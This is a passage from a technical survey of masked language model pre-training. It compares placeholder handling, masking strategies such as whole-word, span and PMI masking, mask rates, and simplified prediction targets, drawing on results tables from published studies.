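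MAE-LM also closed the gap in effective rank, and its real tokens kept a higher effective rank than RoBERTa's during fine-tuning on MNLI. Both results fit the explanation, but another fits it less well. Meng and colleagues suggest that placeholders in the task itself should put the idle dimensions back to use. For example, a film review can be followed by *It was* and a blank, which the model is trained to fill with *great* or *terrible*. MAE-LM's advantage should shrink in that setting, but with 16 training examples per label it was 1.7 points for fine-tuning with blanks and 1.4 points for fine-tuning with a new output layer. The scores varied by several points from one sample of examples to another, and the two models had trained on different amounts of data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

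Researchers who train masked encoders on DNA sequences have raised the same concern. *Enhancing DNA Foundation Models to Address Masking Inefficiencies*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a similar two-part architecture on the grounds that an ordinary encoder devotes parameters and computation to placeholders that never appear in actual use.

### Adding the placeholder late to save computation

Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022) arrived at nearly the same design in *Mask More and Mask Later*, a year before MAE-LM, but for a different reason. A placeholder has no content of its own, so processing it through every layer looks wasteful. They ran the real tokens through the encoder first, then added the placeholders in a second network of only two layers, each half as wide as the encoder's.

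The saving grows with the mask rate. If the program selects half of a 512-token sequence and applies the 80-10-10 rule, about 205 positions get the placeholder, and the encoder processes only the other 307. A 24-layer model trained this way with a short recipe needed 68% of the usual computation. It averaged 85.0 on GLUE, the same as an ordinary encoder trained with 40% of the tokens selected. A 12-layer model trained for longer needed 78% of the computation and scored 85.0, against RoBERTa's 84.9. MAE-LM saves no computation per step, because it hides only 15% of the tokens and its second network is as wide as the encoder.

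Two layers are enough because it is apparently not very hard to recover a word from good representations of its neighbours. Liao and colleagues estimated how much information the vector at the hidden word's position carried about that word in each layer. In an ordinary 24-layer encoder, most of this information appeared within the first few layers. In their own model, the vector carried about as much after a single layer following the encoder as it did in the ordinary encoder's last layer.

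Their model is still worse at filling blanks, with a perplexity of 9.5 compared with 7.8 for an ordinary encoder at the same mask rate. This hardly matters, because the second network does part of the prediction and is discarded after pre-training. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8% when the second network had eight layers instead of two, and Meng and colleagues also got worse results with six layers than with four. A stronger second network can do more of the prediction itself, so the encoder learns less and more of the training is lost when the second network is discarded.

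In contrast to Wettig and colleagues, Liao and colleagues found that the choice of rule mattered. They tried four mixtures with 40% of the tokens selected:

| Placeholder | Unchanged | Random | Average of three GLUE tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 88.9 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 88.2 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 87.9 | 14.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 89.0 | 7.1 |

The benefit evidently comes from the unchanged tokens. Liao and colleagues think that predicting some tokens that are left unchanged in the input narrows the gap between pre-training and fine-tuning. The perplexities mostly reflect how many of the answers are already visible, so they can't be used to choose the best mixture. In a variant with a different kind of second network, 80-10-10 again beat plain placeholders, by 0.7 points, but unchanged tokens alone did no better than random ones. Meng and colleagues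 used plain masking throughout for MAE-LM and still improved on RoBERTa, although they didn't test whether adding unchanged tokens would help further.

### The symbol or the missing word

A placeholder puts an artificial symbol into the text and also takes a word out. *ExLM* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by repeating every token several times before masking. With two copies, *bird* becomes *bird bird*, and the word disappears only if the program masks both. If the program masks each of $k$ copies with probability $p$, the share of words that disappear is $p^k$. With eight copies and 78.9% of the tokens masked, that share is $0.789^8$, or 15%, the same as in ordinary BERT.

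They trained 14 models of BERT-base size in this way and repeated the tokens during fine-tuning as well. Seven of them show the contrast:

| Copies | Placeholders in the input | Words lost | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 38.7% | 15% | 83.1 | 89.7 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 15% | 83.2 | 89.0 |
| 8 | 78.9% | 15% | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| 4 | 78.9% | 38.7% | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 78.9% | 62.2% | 81.3 | 88.7 |
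| 1 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 79.6 | 86.9 |

In the first four rows, the share of lost words stays at 15% while the share of placeholders rises, and accuracy on MNLI falls by 0.8 points. In the last four, the share of placeholders stays at 78.9% while more words are lost, and accuracy falls by another 3.2 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that lost meaning matters much more than the placeholder symbol. The contrast is weaker on QNLI, where the falls are 1.2 and 1.9 points.

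Repetition also changes the task. With eight copies and 78.9% masked, only about a fifth of the predictions are for words whose copies are all masked, and the model can copy the rest from a visible duplicate. This may explain some of the decline in the first four rows. More importantly, every model in the experiment read some placeholders, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more and can't rule out Meng and colleagues' claim that having any in the encoder is harmful.

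When words are missing, the context often allows several incompatible answers. In *This is \_\_\_, and I'm very \_\_\_ to see this*, the blanks could be *amazing* and *glad*, or *terrible* and *sorry*. An ordinary masked model predicts each blank independently, a weakness Xiao and Zhu pointed out, so it can't represent that *amazing* goes with *glad*. Zheng and colleagues' ExLM gives the model several copies of each placeholder, usually four, so that each copy can hold a different candidate. A matrix of transition probabilities links the copies, here connecting *amazing* to *glad* and *terrible* to *sorry*.

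There are now more copies than hidden words, and nothing determines in advance which copy should predict which word. The loss therefore adds up the probabilities of all the allowed assignments:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sum_{A}P(Y,A\mid X'),$$

where $Y$ is the sequence of hidden words, $X'$ is the input with the extra placeholders, and $A$ is one path through the copies that produces $Y$. Listing every path would take far too long, so a dynamic programming algorithm builds the sum word by word, reusing the totals for shorter paths.

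ExLM averaged 86.2 on GLUE and reached an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD 2.0. Zheng and colleagues compare it with RoBERTa scores of 85.2 and 81.5, the same scores that Meng and colleagues use, so ExLM and MAE-LM gained about the same amount over the same baseline. Yet ExLM works in nearly the opposite way. It hides 15% of the tokens and uses four copies of each placeholder, so placeholders make up about 40% of its input. Its scores would be hard to explain if the placeholder symbol itself caused most of the harm.

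The extra positions also require more computation. In a shorter training run, ExLM averaged 81.4 on four GLUE tasks and an ordinary masked model averaged 79.6, but an ordinary model trained with as much computation as ExLM reached 80.7. Training the ordinary model for longer therefore produced more than half of the improvement.

### What current encoders do

Neither MAE-LM nor late insertion has become standard. Park and colleagues observe that recent encoders have hardly changed BERT's masking recipe, and these encoders still process placeholders from the first layer on. Some projects apply the 80-10-10 rule and others use plain placeholders. The rule probably survives more because it is the default in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to train encoders, than because of the evidence for it. The choice makes little difference for an ordinary encoder that someone will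 fine-tune, but Devlin and colleagues' name-finding test is still a reason to include some unchanged tokens if the encoder will stay frozen.

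## Which tokens are hidden and what each kind of blank teaches

Some blanks take more knowledge to fill than others:

- *The birds on the old wire \_\_\_ singing.* The verb has to agree with *birds*, although *wire* is closer.
- *She poured the coffee into a \_\_\_.* The model has to learn what people pour coffee into.
- *Anna thanked Tom because \_\_\_ had fixed her bike.* The right pronoun depends on who did the fixing.
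- *Marie Curie was born in \_\_\_.* Only a fact about Curie narrows this down to *Warsaw* or *1867*.
- *The company moved its office to \_\_\_ Kong.* The neighbouring word gives the answer away, so the rest of the sentence hardly matters.

BERT's program picks positions uniformly at random, without distinguishing between these cases. Several research groups have tried to remove the giveaways by hiding related tokens together.

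### Whole words

Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, give the example of *eigenvalue*, which is split into *e*, *igen*, *val* and *ue*. If only *igen* is hidden, the model can restore it from the other three pieces without using the rest of the sentence. When each token has an independent 15% chance of being hidden, the other three pieces all stay visible in 61% of the cases where *igen* is hidden ($0.85^3$), and all three are hidden with it in only 0.3% ($0.15^3$).

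Whole-word masking prevents this. The program groups the tokens into words, picks words at random until it has 15% of the tokens, and treats all the pieces of a word alike. Google released a version of BERT trained this way in 2019.

Levine and colleagues measured the effect by training BERT-base models with smaller and smaller vocabularies, which split more words into pieces. The scores are F1 on SQuAD 2.0.

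| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Uniform masking | Whole-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 |

With a smaller vocabulary, less text also fits into 512 tokens, which hurts both methods. But uniform masking lost 6.5 points and whole-word masking only 2.1, so most of the loss seems to come from the easy blanks inside words. With the usual vocabulary, English words rarely split, and whole-word masking helps by only 0.4 points.

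### Spans

The same problem occurs between words. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, point out that *Denver* is much easier to predict when the next word is visibly *Broncos* than when both are missing. Their program therefore hides runs of consecutive words:

1. It draws a length from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.2, limited to ten words. Short spans are the most common, and the average is 3.8 words.
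2. It picks a random word as the start and selects the whole span.
3. It repeats this until it has selected 15% of the tokens.

Joshi and colleagues compared these random spans with four other ways of selecting tokens. In two of them, a separate program found named entities or noun phrases, and half of the selections came from those phrases.

| What the program selects | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Coreference | MNLI | GLUE average |
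|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 83.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Whole words | 84.3 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Named entities | 84.8 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Noun phrases | 85.0 | 77.7 | 76.7 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Random spans | 85.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

Random spans did best on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, where the answer is itself a span of text. On most tasks they did about as well as linguistic phrases or better, and they don't require a parser. The GLUE average barely changed.

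Coreference, the task of finding which expressions refer to the same thing, was the exception, since hiding single tokens worked better than every alternative. To make up for this, SpanBERT adds a second loss that trains the model to predict each hidden token from the vectors just outside the span and the token's position within it. In a related comparison, adding this loss raised the coreference score from 76.3 to 79.0. The published SpanBERT results come from a model trained with this loss and without next sentence prediction, so they don't measure the effect of span masking alone.

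### Collocations

A random span often covers half of a phrase and some unrelated words beside it. Levine and colleagues instead look for collocations, groups of words that occur together far more often than chance would predict. For two words, the measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1w_2)=\log\frac{p(w_1w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}.$$

Suppose a collection of 100 million words contains *Hong* and *Kong* 5,000 times each and *Hong Kong* 4,800 times. If the two words were independent, the pair would have a probability of $0.00005^2$. It occurs 19,200 times as often as that, so its PMI is $\log 19{,}200$, or 9.9. Now suppose *of* makes up 3% of the words, *the* 6%, and *of the* 0.6% of the pairs. This pair is 125 times as common as *Hong Kong*, but only 3.3 times as common as it would be by chance, so its PMI is 1.2.

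For longer phrases, the obvious extension divides the phrase's probability by the product of the probabilities of its words. That gives *Kuala Lumpur is* a high score merely because it contains *Kuala Lumpur*. Levine and colleagues therefore consider every way of cutting the phrase into shorter pieces and keep the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_n(w_1\ldots w_n)=\min_{\sigma}\ \log\frac{p(w_1\ldots w_n)}{\prod_{s\in\sigma}p(s)},$$

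where $\sigma$ is one way of cutting the phrase and $s$ is a piece of it. Cutting *Kuala Lumpur is* before *is* leaves two pieces that have little to do with each other, so the phrase drops from about 43,000th place among three-word phrases to 1.6 millionth. *Editor in chief* has no such weak point and rises from 210,000th to 33,000th.

Before training, a program ranks phrases of two to five words that occur more than ten times in the training text and keeps the top 800,000. These phrases contain about half of the tokens in the text. During training, the program treats each phrase and each remaining word as one unit, and randomly chooses units to hide until it has selected 15% of the tokens.

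Levine and colleagues trained BERT-base models with all three methods on the same code. The table shows development scores. (The second and third runs did not include uniform masking.)

| Training | Selection | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps, 16 GB of text | Uniform | 79.6 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| | Spans | 80.3 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| | PMI | 81.4 | 70.1 | 84.1 |
| 2.4 million steps, 16 GB | Spans | 82.7 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
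| | PMI | 83.3 | 72.3 | 84.7 |
| 2.4 million steps, 54 GB | Spans | 83.2 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| | PMI | 83.9 | 74.8 | 86.0 |

In the shortest run, PMI masking matched span masking's final SQuAD score in about half the steps. In the longer run on the same text, PMI masking levelled off and span masking nearly caught up. Adding more text restored some of the lead. Models thus seem to learn faster from a given text with PMI masking, but the advantage shrinks once they have seen that text many times.

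The ranking reverses when the models predict a single hidden token, with perplexities of 2.96 for uniform masking, 4.30 for span masking and 21.85 for PMI masking. The uniformly masked model was trained on exactly this task, while the PMI-masked model rarely had to predict one word of a collocation from the others. Learning to predict *Hong* before *Kong* evidently does little for reading comprehension.

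### A higher mask rate does much of the same work

All of these comparisons hid 15% of the tokens. Wettig and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of BERT-large size at mask rates from 15% to 40%. Every method did best above 15%, but the best rate for uniform masking was higher than for span or PMI masking. When each method used its best rate, uniform masking did about as well as the others and sometimes better. On SQuAD, raising the rate could help more than changing the method.

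Part of the reason is that a higher mask rate hides whole phrases much more often. If the program hides each token independently with probability $m$, it hides both words of *Hong Kong* with probability $m^2$, which is 2.3% at a mask rate of 15% and 16% at 40%. That is a sevenfold increase, and for a three-token phrase the increase is nineteenfold. Wettig and colleagues counted the collocations that uniform masking hid completely in one pass through the text, and found about eight times as many at 40% as at 15%. Uniform masking at 40% hid roughly as many as PMI masking does at 15%.

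Hiding more tokens also gives the model more predictions to learn from and less context to use, two effects that the next section separates, so the catch-up doesn't prove that hiding collocations helps. Wettig and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, on English and mostly with a short recipe. Still, their result weakens the case for PMI masking as a permanent improvement, since an engineer can get a similar benefit by raising the mask rate.

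### Turkish words

Whole-word masking should matter more in a language that builds long words out of suffixes. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, considered it for a Turkish encoder. In a sample of 15.9 million words, their tokeniser split 95% of the distinct words into pieces but only 41% of word occurrences, because the most common words stay whole. Whole-word and uniform masking treat the other 59% identically. They judged that whole-word masking could affect too few words to justify a test, and trained with uniform masking.

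The ceiling is higher than they suggest, because they treat 41%, the share of words that are split, as a share of tokens. Each split word produces at least two tokens, so split words must account for at least 58% of the tokens. Their tokeniser averages about 1.57 tokens per word on a set of Turkish exam questions. In Levine and colleagues' English experiment, whole-word masking added 1.7 points when the tokeniser averaged 1.22 tokens per word and 4.8 points when it averaged 2.06.

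That comparison has limits, since a tiny English vocabulary cuts words at fairly arbitrary places. A Turkish suffix often marks number, case or tense, and predicting it can require the rest of the sentence even when the root is visible. MoganBert-TR also hid 30% of the tokens for most of its masked training, which hides neighbouring pieces together more often than a lower rate would. Uniform masking may well have been a reasonable choice, but confirming that would take a training run.

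### Selecting tokens by difficulty

Recent methods choose tokens according to how hard they are to predict. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), an entry to the BabyLM contest for models trained on small amounts of text, hides difficult tokens more often as training goes on. It cites earlier work that adjusted the selection by part of speech, on the grounds that some classes of word are too easy to be worth the training time. Another entry, *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025), favours rare tokens. It performed about as well as baselines that combine masked and next-token training, although it also used a different training objective.

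Harder blanks may not be better. Hiding the tokens that the model predicts least confidently leaves a context of tokens it predicts more confidently, while hiding the easiest tokens leaves a more uncertain context. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) compares these options. It measures the uncertainty of each token by its entropy, which is high when many tokens seem possible, and hides the 15% with the highest, lowest or middle values. Another version switches at random between the highest and lowest from batch to batch.

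Harder blanks also aren't always more useful. A surname in a news story may be almost impossible to guess from the rest of the text, however good the model is, and repeated failures on it would teach the model little. PMI masking is more selective because it removes easy clues without targeting words that the context can't determine.

### Blanks that resemble the task

One theory of why masking works is that filling some blanks resembles the tasks the model is later used for. Filling in *I \_\_\_ this movie* with *like* or *hate* is close to judging whether a review is positive, whereas *I like \_\_\_ movie* teaches nothing obvious about sentiment. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) calls the two kinds cloze-like and generic, and tests how much each contributes.

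They began with an artificial case, using half of the training data from SST-2, GLUE's film-review task, and adding the correct label to the end of each review, as in *beautiful movie positive*. Hiding the label makes pre-training the same as the task itself. They pre-trained small Transformers with different shares of these perfect blanks, hiding a random word of the review the rest of the time, and then fine-tuned them on the other half of the data without the added labels. Accuracy was lower with 80% perfect blanks than with 100%. With 20%, it was barely higher than with no pre-training, and with 0%, it was lower than with no pre-training. If real pre-training depended on a small share of helpful blanks, it should therefore work badly.

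For a more realistic test, they continued BERT's pre-training on text from three classification tasks: film reviews, extreme partisanship in news, and news topics. They used lists of relevant words, such as words expressing sentiment, to decide which blanks counted as cloze-like. They trained one version only on these blanks, another on all the other blanks, and a third with uniform masking. They then fine-tuned each version on a few labelled examples (20 for two of the tasks) and averaged the results over 20 trials.

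The cloze-like version was the most accurate on average, but uniform masking was much closer in accuracy to the version given extra training without cloze-like blanks. Even that version beat BERT without the extra training. Most of the benefit of uniform masking therefore came from blanks with no obvious connection to the task. The word lists are approximate. Every version also started from a BERT that had already trained on both kinds of blank, so the experiment measures additional learning and doesn't show where BERT's abilities first came from.

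### From co-occurrence to grammar

Zhang and Hashimoto draw their explanation from statistics, where a standard way to find which variables directly influence each other is to predict each variable from all the rest and see which ones help. Masked language modelling does much the same with words.

Ordinary PMI is a poor guide to direct links, because words also occur together when they share a topic. *Nest* and *egg* are common in texts about birds, even in sentences where they have no grammatical connection. The remedy is to measure how much one word tells us about another when the rest of the sentence is already known:

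$$I(x_i;x_j\mid X_{\setminus\{i,j\}})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_j,X_{\setminus\{i,j\}})}{p(x_i\mid X_{\setminus\{i,j\}})}\right].$$

Here $X_{\setminus\{i,j\}}$ is the sentence with both words hidden, and the average is taken over the words that could fill the two places. Suppose a model gives *worm* a probability of 0.1 in *The early bird catches the \_\_\_*, and 0.02 when *catches* is also hidden. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.6, so *catches* is informative about *worm* even when the model can see the rest of the sentence.

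If $Z$ is the hidden topic, leaving it out of the condition changes this mutual information by at most $2H(Z\mid X_{\setminus\{i,j\}})$, twice the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading the other words. When those words make the topic clear, the mutual information is close to the direct dependence. A masked model's estimate of the mutual information is off by no more than the average divergence between its predictions and the true distribution. Training reduces that divergence, so a model that fills blanks well must also have captured these dependencies.

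The mathematics does not guarantee that the dependencies are grammatical. To test whether they are, Zhang and Hashimoto estimated the mutual information between every pair of words in a sentence, using BERT to sample possible fillers for both places. They then linked the words into the tree with the highest total mutual information and compared it with the tree drawn by linguists. They used 389 newspaper sentences of up to ten words, and the score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction.

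| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5% |
| PMI from word counts | 33.9% |
| Link every word to the next | 54.1% |
| Klein and Manning's 2004 parser, trained without labelled trees | 55.9% |
| Conditional mutual information from BERT | 58.7% |

The method beats linking neighbours by only 4.6 points overall, but it finds different links. It found 59% of those between a verb and its direct object, compared with 30% for linking neighbours, and 43% of those between words joined by a conjunction, compared with 8%. It did worse on numbers, with 51% against 93%. Some of its errors are defensible, such as linking *or* to *either* in a sentence where the linguists' tree attached *or* to a noun.

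BERT learns some grammar from statistical dependence, even though no blanks are designed to teach it. This doesn't show whether its benchmark scores depend on that grammar.

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa models on 16 gigabytes of text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned them on ordinary text. Every word moved from its original place, so *The early bird catches the worm* could become *catches the early worm bird the*. Another version shuffled the text but kept groups of four words intact. As a control, they built a corpus by drawing words at random according to their frequency, so that words in the same sentence had no relation to each other.

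The table includes PAWS, a task designed to require word order, in which the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning.

| Pre-training text | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, groups of four words kept | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled words | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 66.9 | 71.9 | 58.6 |
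| No pre-training | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Pre-training on fully shuffled text gave 83% to 89% of the improvement that natural text gave over no pre-training, while randomly drawn words gave far less. Most of the improvement on these tasks evidently comes from learning which words occur in the same sentence. CoLA, the grammaticality task, might have shown a larger effect of shuffling, but the natural-order model's score there had a standard deviation of 21 points, too large for a useful comparison.

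Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked pre-training succeeds mostly because it captures such co-occurrence. Their results are also partly explained by some tasks not needing syntax and by models learning word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, accuracy fell only slightly on QNLI and on a task about duplicate questions, so those tasks hardly need word order. Accuracy fell noticeably on the other tasks, even for models pre-trained on shuffled text, which means that those models had been learning to use word order from the fine-tuning examples.

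The model pre-trained on shuffled text did much worse than the natural-order model when tested without fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues hid a verb separated from its subject by another noun, and checked whether each model preferred the correct singular or plural form. The natural-order model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural word order in pre-training does help a model learn grammar, but a model can score well on most of GLUE without it.

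Sinha and colleagues also trained a model on natural text without position vectors, and it scored only 77.6 on QNLI and 63.4 on MNLI. They fine-tuned that model without position vectors too, so it could not learn word order at either stage. Its low scores therefore don't show that positions are essential in pre-training.

### Predicting less than the word

Another way to find out what a blank teaches is to have the model predict less than the whole token. In *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*, Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base to predict only the first character of each hidden token, so *cat* and *computer* have the same answer. This reduces the choice from a whole vocabulary to 29 classes. After five days on two GPUs, the model averaged 76.7 on GLUE, compared with 77.6 for ordinary masking. A model that predicted only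 whether the token was a common function word, a digit, a punctuation mark or a content word averaged 72.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this last target was too easy, and that a good pre-training task should be moderately difficult.

In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) had the model predict something no person could work out by intuition: the remainder when the sum of the numerical codes of a token's characters is divided by five. For *worm*, the sum is 453, so the answer is 3. In another version, the answer was a random number from 0 to 4.

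| What the model predicts | GLUE, 12 layers | GLUE, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Its first character | 76.7 | 72.6 |
| The remainder | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| A random number | 56.4 | 68.1 |

Predicting the remainder works surprisingly well because each word always has the same remainder. The model still has to work out which words fit the context, then add up the probabilities of those that share a remainder. Each answer carries less information than the word itself would, but the same knowledge of context helps the model predict it. Small classifiers trained on the vectors recovered the tense of the main verb equally well from the remainder model and the ordinary one.

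Alajrami and Aletras infer that the amount of data and the size of the model may matter more than the objective, but the last row of the table complicates this. A random number has no connection to the text, yet the four-layer model trained on it came within 6.6 points of ordinary masking. Its score probably owes much more to fine-tuning than to pre-training. If so, the GLUE average is a poor way to compare objectives on models this small. The twelve-layer models' scores differ more clearly. All the models had short training runs, with only 32 sequences per step for the larger size, so a richer target might increase its lead with more training.

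Training a model to predict more characters of each masked word brings modest gains. In *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?* (2023), predicting the first five characters instead of only the first raised the average over eight fine-tuning tasks from 78.2 to 78.9, and predicting nine added nothing. Predicting the whole token, as in ordinary masking, had a clearer advantage in Yamaguchi and colleagues' SQuAD test, where it reached an F1 of 84.8, compared with 82.0 for first-character prediction.

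## The mask rate as two rates: corruption and prediction

BERT used a mask rate of 15%, and most encoders of the next four years copied it. The usual justification, which Devlin and colleagues gave on a slide, is that too little masking makes training require too much compute, while too much masking leaves too little context. The table shows this trade-off for a sequence of 128 tokens with uniform masking.

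| Mask rate | Tokens to predict | Visible tokens | Hidden tokens with both neighbours visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 109 | 72% |
| 40% | 51 | 77 | 36% |
| 80% | 102 | 26 | 4% |

This argument explains why some middle rate should work best, but not why that rate should be 15%. It also involves two rates. The corruption rate is the share of input tokens that the program hides or changes, and the prediction rate is the share whose predictions count towards the loss. Ordinary masking sets both to the same number, so increasing the number of predictions reduces the context available for making them.

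### Masking 40% or 80% of the text

Wettig and colleagues trained encoders at mask rates from 15% to 80%. To make so many runs practical, they used a short recipe that Izsak, Berchansky and Levy designed in 2021 for academic budgets. It trains a 24-layer model with 354 million parameters for 23,000 steps, on batches of 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, with a peak learning rate twenty times BERT's. One run takes about a day on eight consumer graphics cards. The model processes about 12 billion tokens, counting repeats, so it makes 1.8 billion predictions at a mask rate of 15% and 4.8 billion at 40%.

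The table gives development scores. The last row is a model that went straight to fine-tuning with random weights.

| Mask rate | Perplexity | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 59.2 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 69.4 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 61.0 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 1,141 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 38.7 | 86.2 |
| No pre-training | – | 61.5 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 10.8 |

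The best rate overall was 40%. On several tasks the 40% model matched the 15% model's final score in about half the training time. The gain on SQuAD is fairly large, but most of the others are small enough to be partly chance, since each rate had only one pre-training run. On CoLA, for example, the 40% model scored 1.8 points higher than the 15% model on the development data but 1.1 points lower on the official test data. The 40% rate also did better in a French repetition of the experiment, by 0.6 points on the development data and 0.2 on the test data.

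At a mask rate of 80%, the sentence *We study high masking rates for pre-training language models* can shrink to *We high models*, and nobody could restore the rest. The model's perplexity of 1,141 shows that it can't either. (Each model's perplexity is measured on text masked at its own rate.) Yet after fine-tuning, the 80% model surprisingly kept 96% of the 15% model's score on MNLI, 97% on QNLI and 98% on SQuAD.

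Wettig and colleagues summarise this as more than 95% of the performance, which is a little generous because a model with no pre-training already scores 61.5 on MNLI. A fairer measure is how much of the improvement over that model remains. By this measure, the model trained with 80% masking kept 98% of the benefit of pre-training on SQuAD, 90% on QNLI, 85% on MNLI and only 57% on CoLA.

Wettig and colleagues suggest that a model can learn useful representations even from tokens it cannot recover. This could work because a wrong guess can still produce a useful gradient. Suppose the only helpful visible word in a passage is *bird*, and the hidden word is *worm*. If the model raises the probability of *worm* from one in 100,000 to one in 5,000, it is still almost certain to guess wrong, but its loss falls by 3.0 and it has learned to associate the two words. Sinha and colleagues' experiments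 with shuffled sentences showed that such associations are enough for much of GLUE. A model trained with 80% of tokens masked sees both neighbours of a hidden word only 4% of the time, so it gets little practice with word order, which would explain its low score on CoLA.

### Grammar at high mask rates

Wettig and colleagues also tested their models on BLiMP, which measures grammar without fine-tuning. The model trained at an 80% mask rate was about 90% as accurate as models trained at lower rates. Guessing scores 50%, so this comparison understates the loss. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 72%, for instance, would remove more than a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing.

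Performance fell most on filler-gap dependencies and island effects. In a filler-gap dependency, a word at the front of a clause belongs to an empty place later on. *What* is the object of *catch* in *What did the early bird catch?*, so adding a second object, as in *What did the early bird catch the worm?*, is wrong. Island effects restrict where the empty place can be. English speakers accept *The bird caught the worm and the beetle* but not *What did the bird catch the worm and?* To learn either pattern, a model has to connect words that can be far apart and detect that something between them is missing. With four fifths of the tokens hidden, it can rarely determine whether the place after *catch* is empty or masked.

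The test may exaggerate the decline because it hides only one token at a time. A model trained with only a fifth of each passage visible is then tested with nearly all of it visible, a mismatch that fine-tuning would help to correct.

### Separating the two rates

To find out why a 40% mask rate worked better than 15%, Wettig and colleagues varied the corruption and prediction rates independently. It is easy to set the prediction rate below the corruption rate. For example, the program can hide 40% of the tokens and count only half of those hidden tokens in the loss.

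For the prediction rate to exceed the corruption rate, the program has to make copies of each sequence. To predict 40% of the tokens while hiding only 20%, it makes two copies and hides a different 20% in each. In a ten-token sequence, it might hide tokens 2 and 7 in the first copy and tokens 4 and 9 in the second. The model makes four predictions for the sequence, each with eight of the ten tokens visible. The encoder processes both copies, so the step takes about twice as much computation.

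| Corruption | Prediction | Copies | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | STS-B | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 84.5 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 92.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 1 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 84.1 | 91.3 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 2 | 85.7 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| 10% | 40% | 4 | 86.3 | 92.3 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 93.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 8 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 93.9 |

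Predicting more tokens helps. With corruption at 40%, halving the prediction rate lowered four of the five scores by up to a point. This is probably because each step averages the gradient over all its predictions, so extra predictions make the average less noisy, much as a larger batch does. A batch in this recipe yields about 79,000 predictions at a mask rate of 15% and 210,000 at 40%.

Corrupting more tokens hurts performance. With the prediction rate held at 40%, lowering the corruption rate from 40% to 5% raised MNLI accuracy by 2.4 points, and half of that gain came from lowering it to 20%. When both rates rise together from 20% to 40%, as in ordinary masking, MNLI accuracy improves by 0.4 points because the extra predictions help slightly more than the lost context hurts.

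The evidence on prediction is stronger than the evidence on corruption. Halving the prediction rate leaves the encoder's computation unchanged, so that comparison isolates the effect of predicting fewer tokens. Most of the evidence on corruption comes from models that processed two, four or eight copies of every sequence. They therefore saw each sentence in several different contexts at every step, which could itself have helped. The only single-copy test compares 40% corruption with 20%, with the model predicting 20% of the tokens in both cases. Less corruption raised the score by 0.4 points on MNLI and 0.7 on QNLI, but the other three scores barely changed, and two of them fell.

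Making copies is also an inefficient use of computation. In a separate experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained an ordinary model with a 15% mask rate for 5.4 times as many steps, and it reached 87.5 on MNLI. The model with 5% corruption used eight times the usual computation and reached 86.9. They propose looking for methods that encode a sequence once and then predict many small sets of hidden tokens, perhaps by restricting which positions can attend to each other.

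Wettig and colleagues report no observable benefit from extra corruption without extra predictions in their comparison with 40% corruption and 20% prediction. They were looking for a regularising effect, in which the harder task would stop the model from fitting accidental details of its training data.

### Model size

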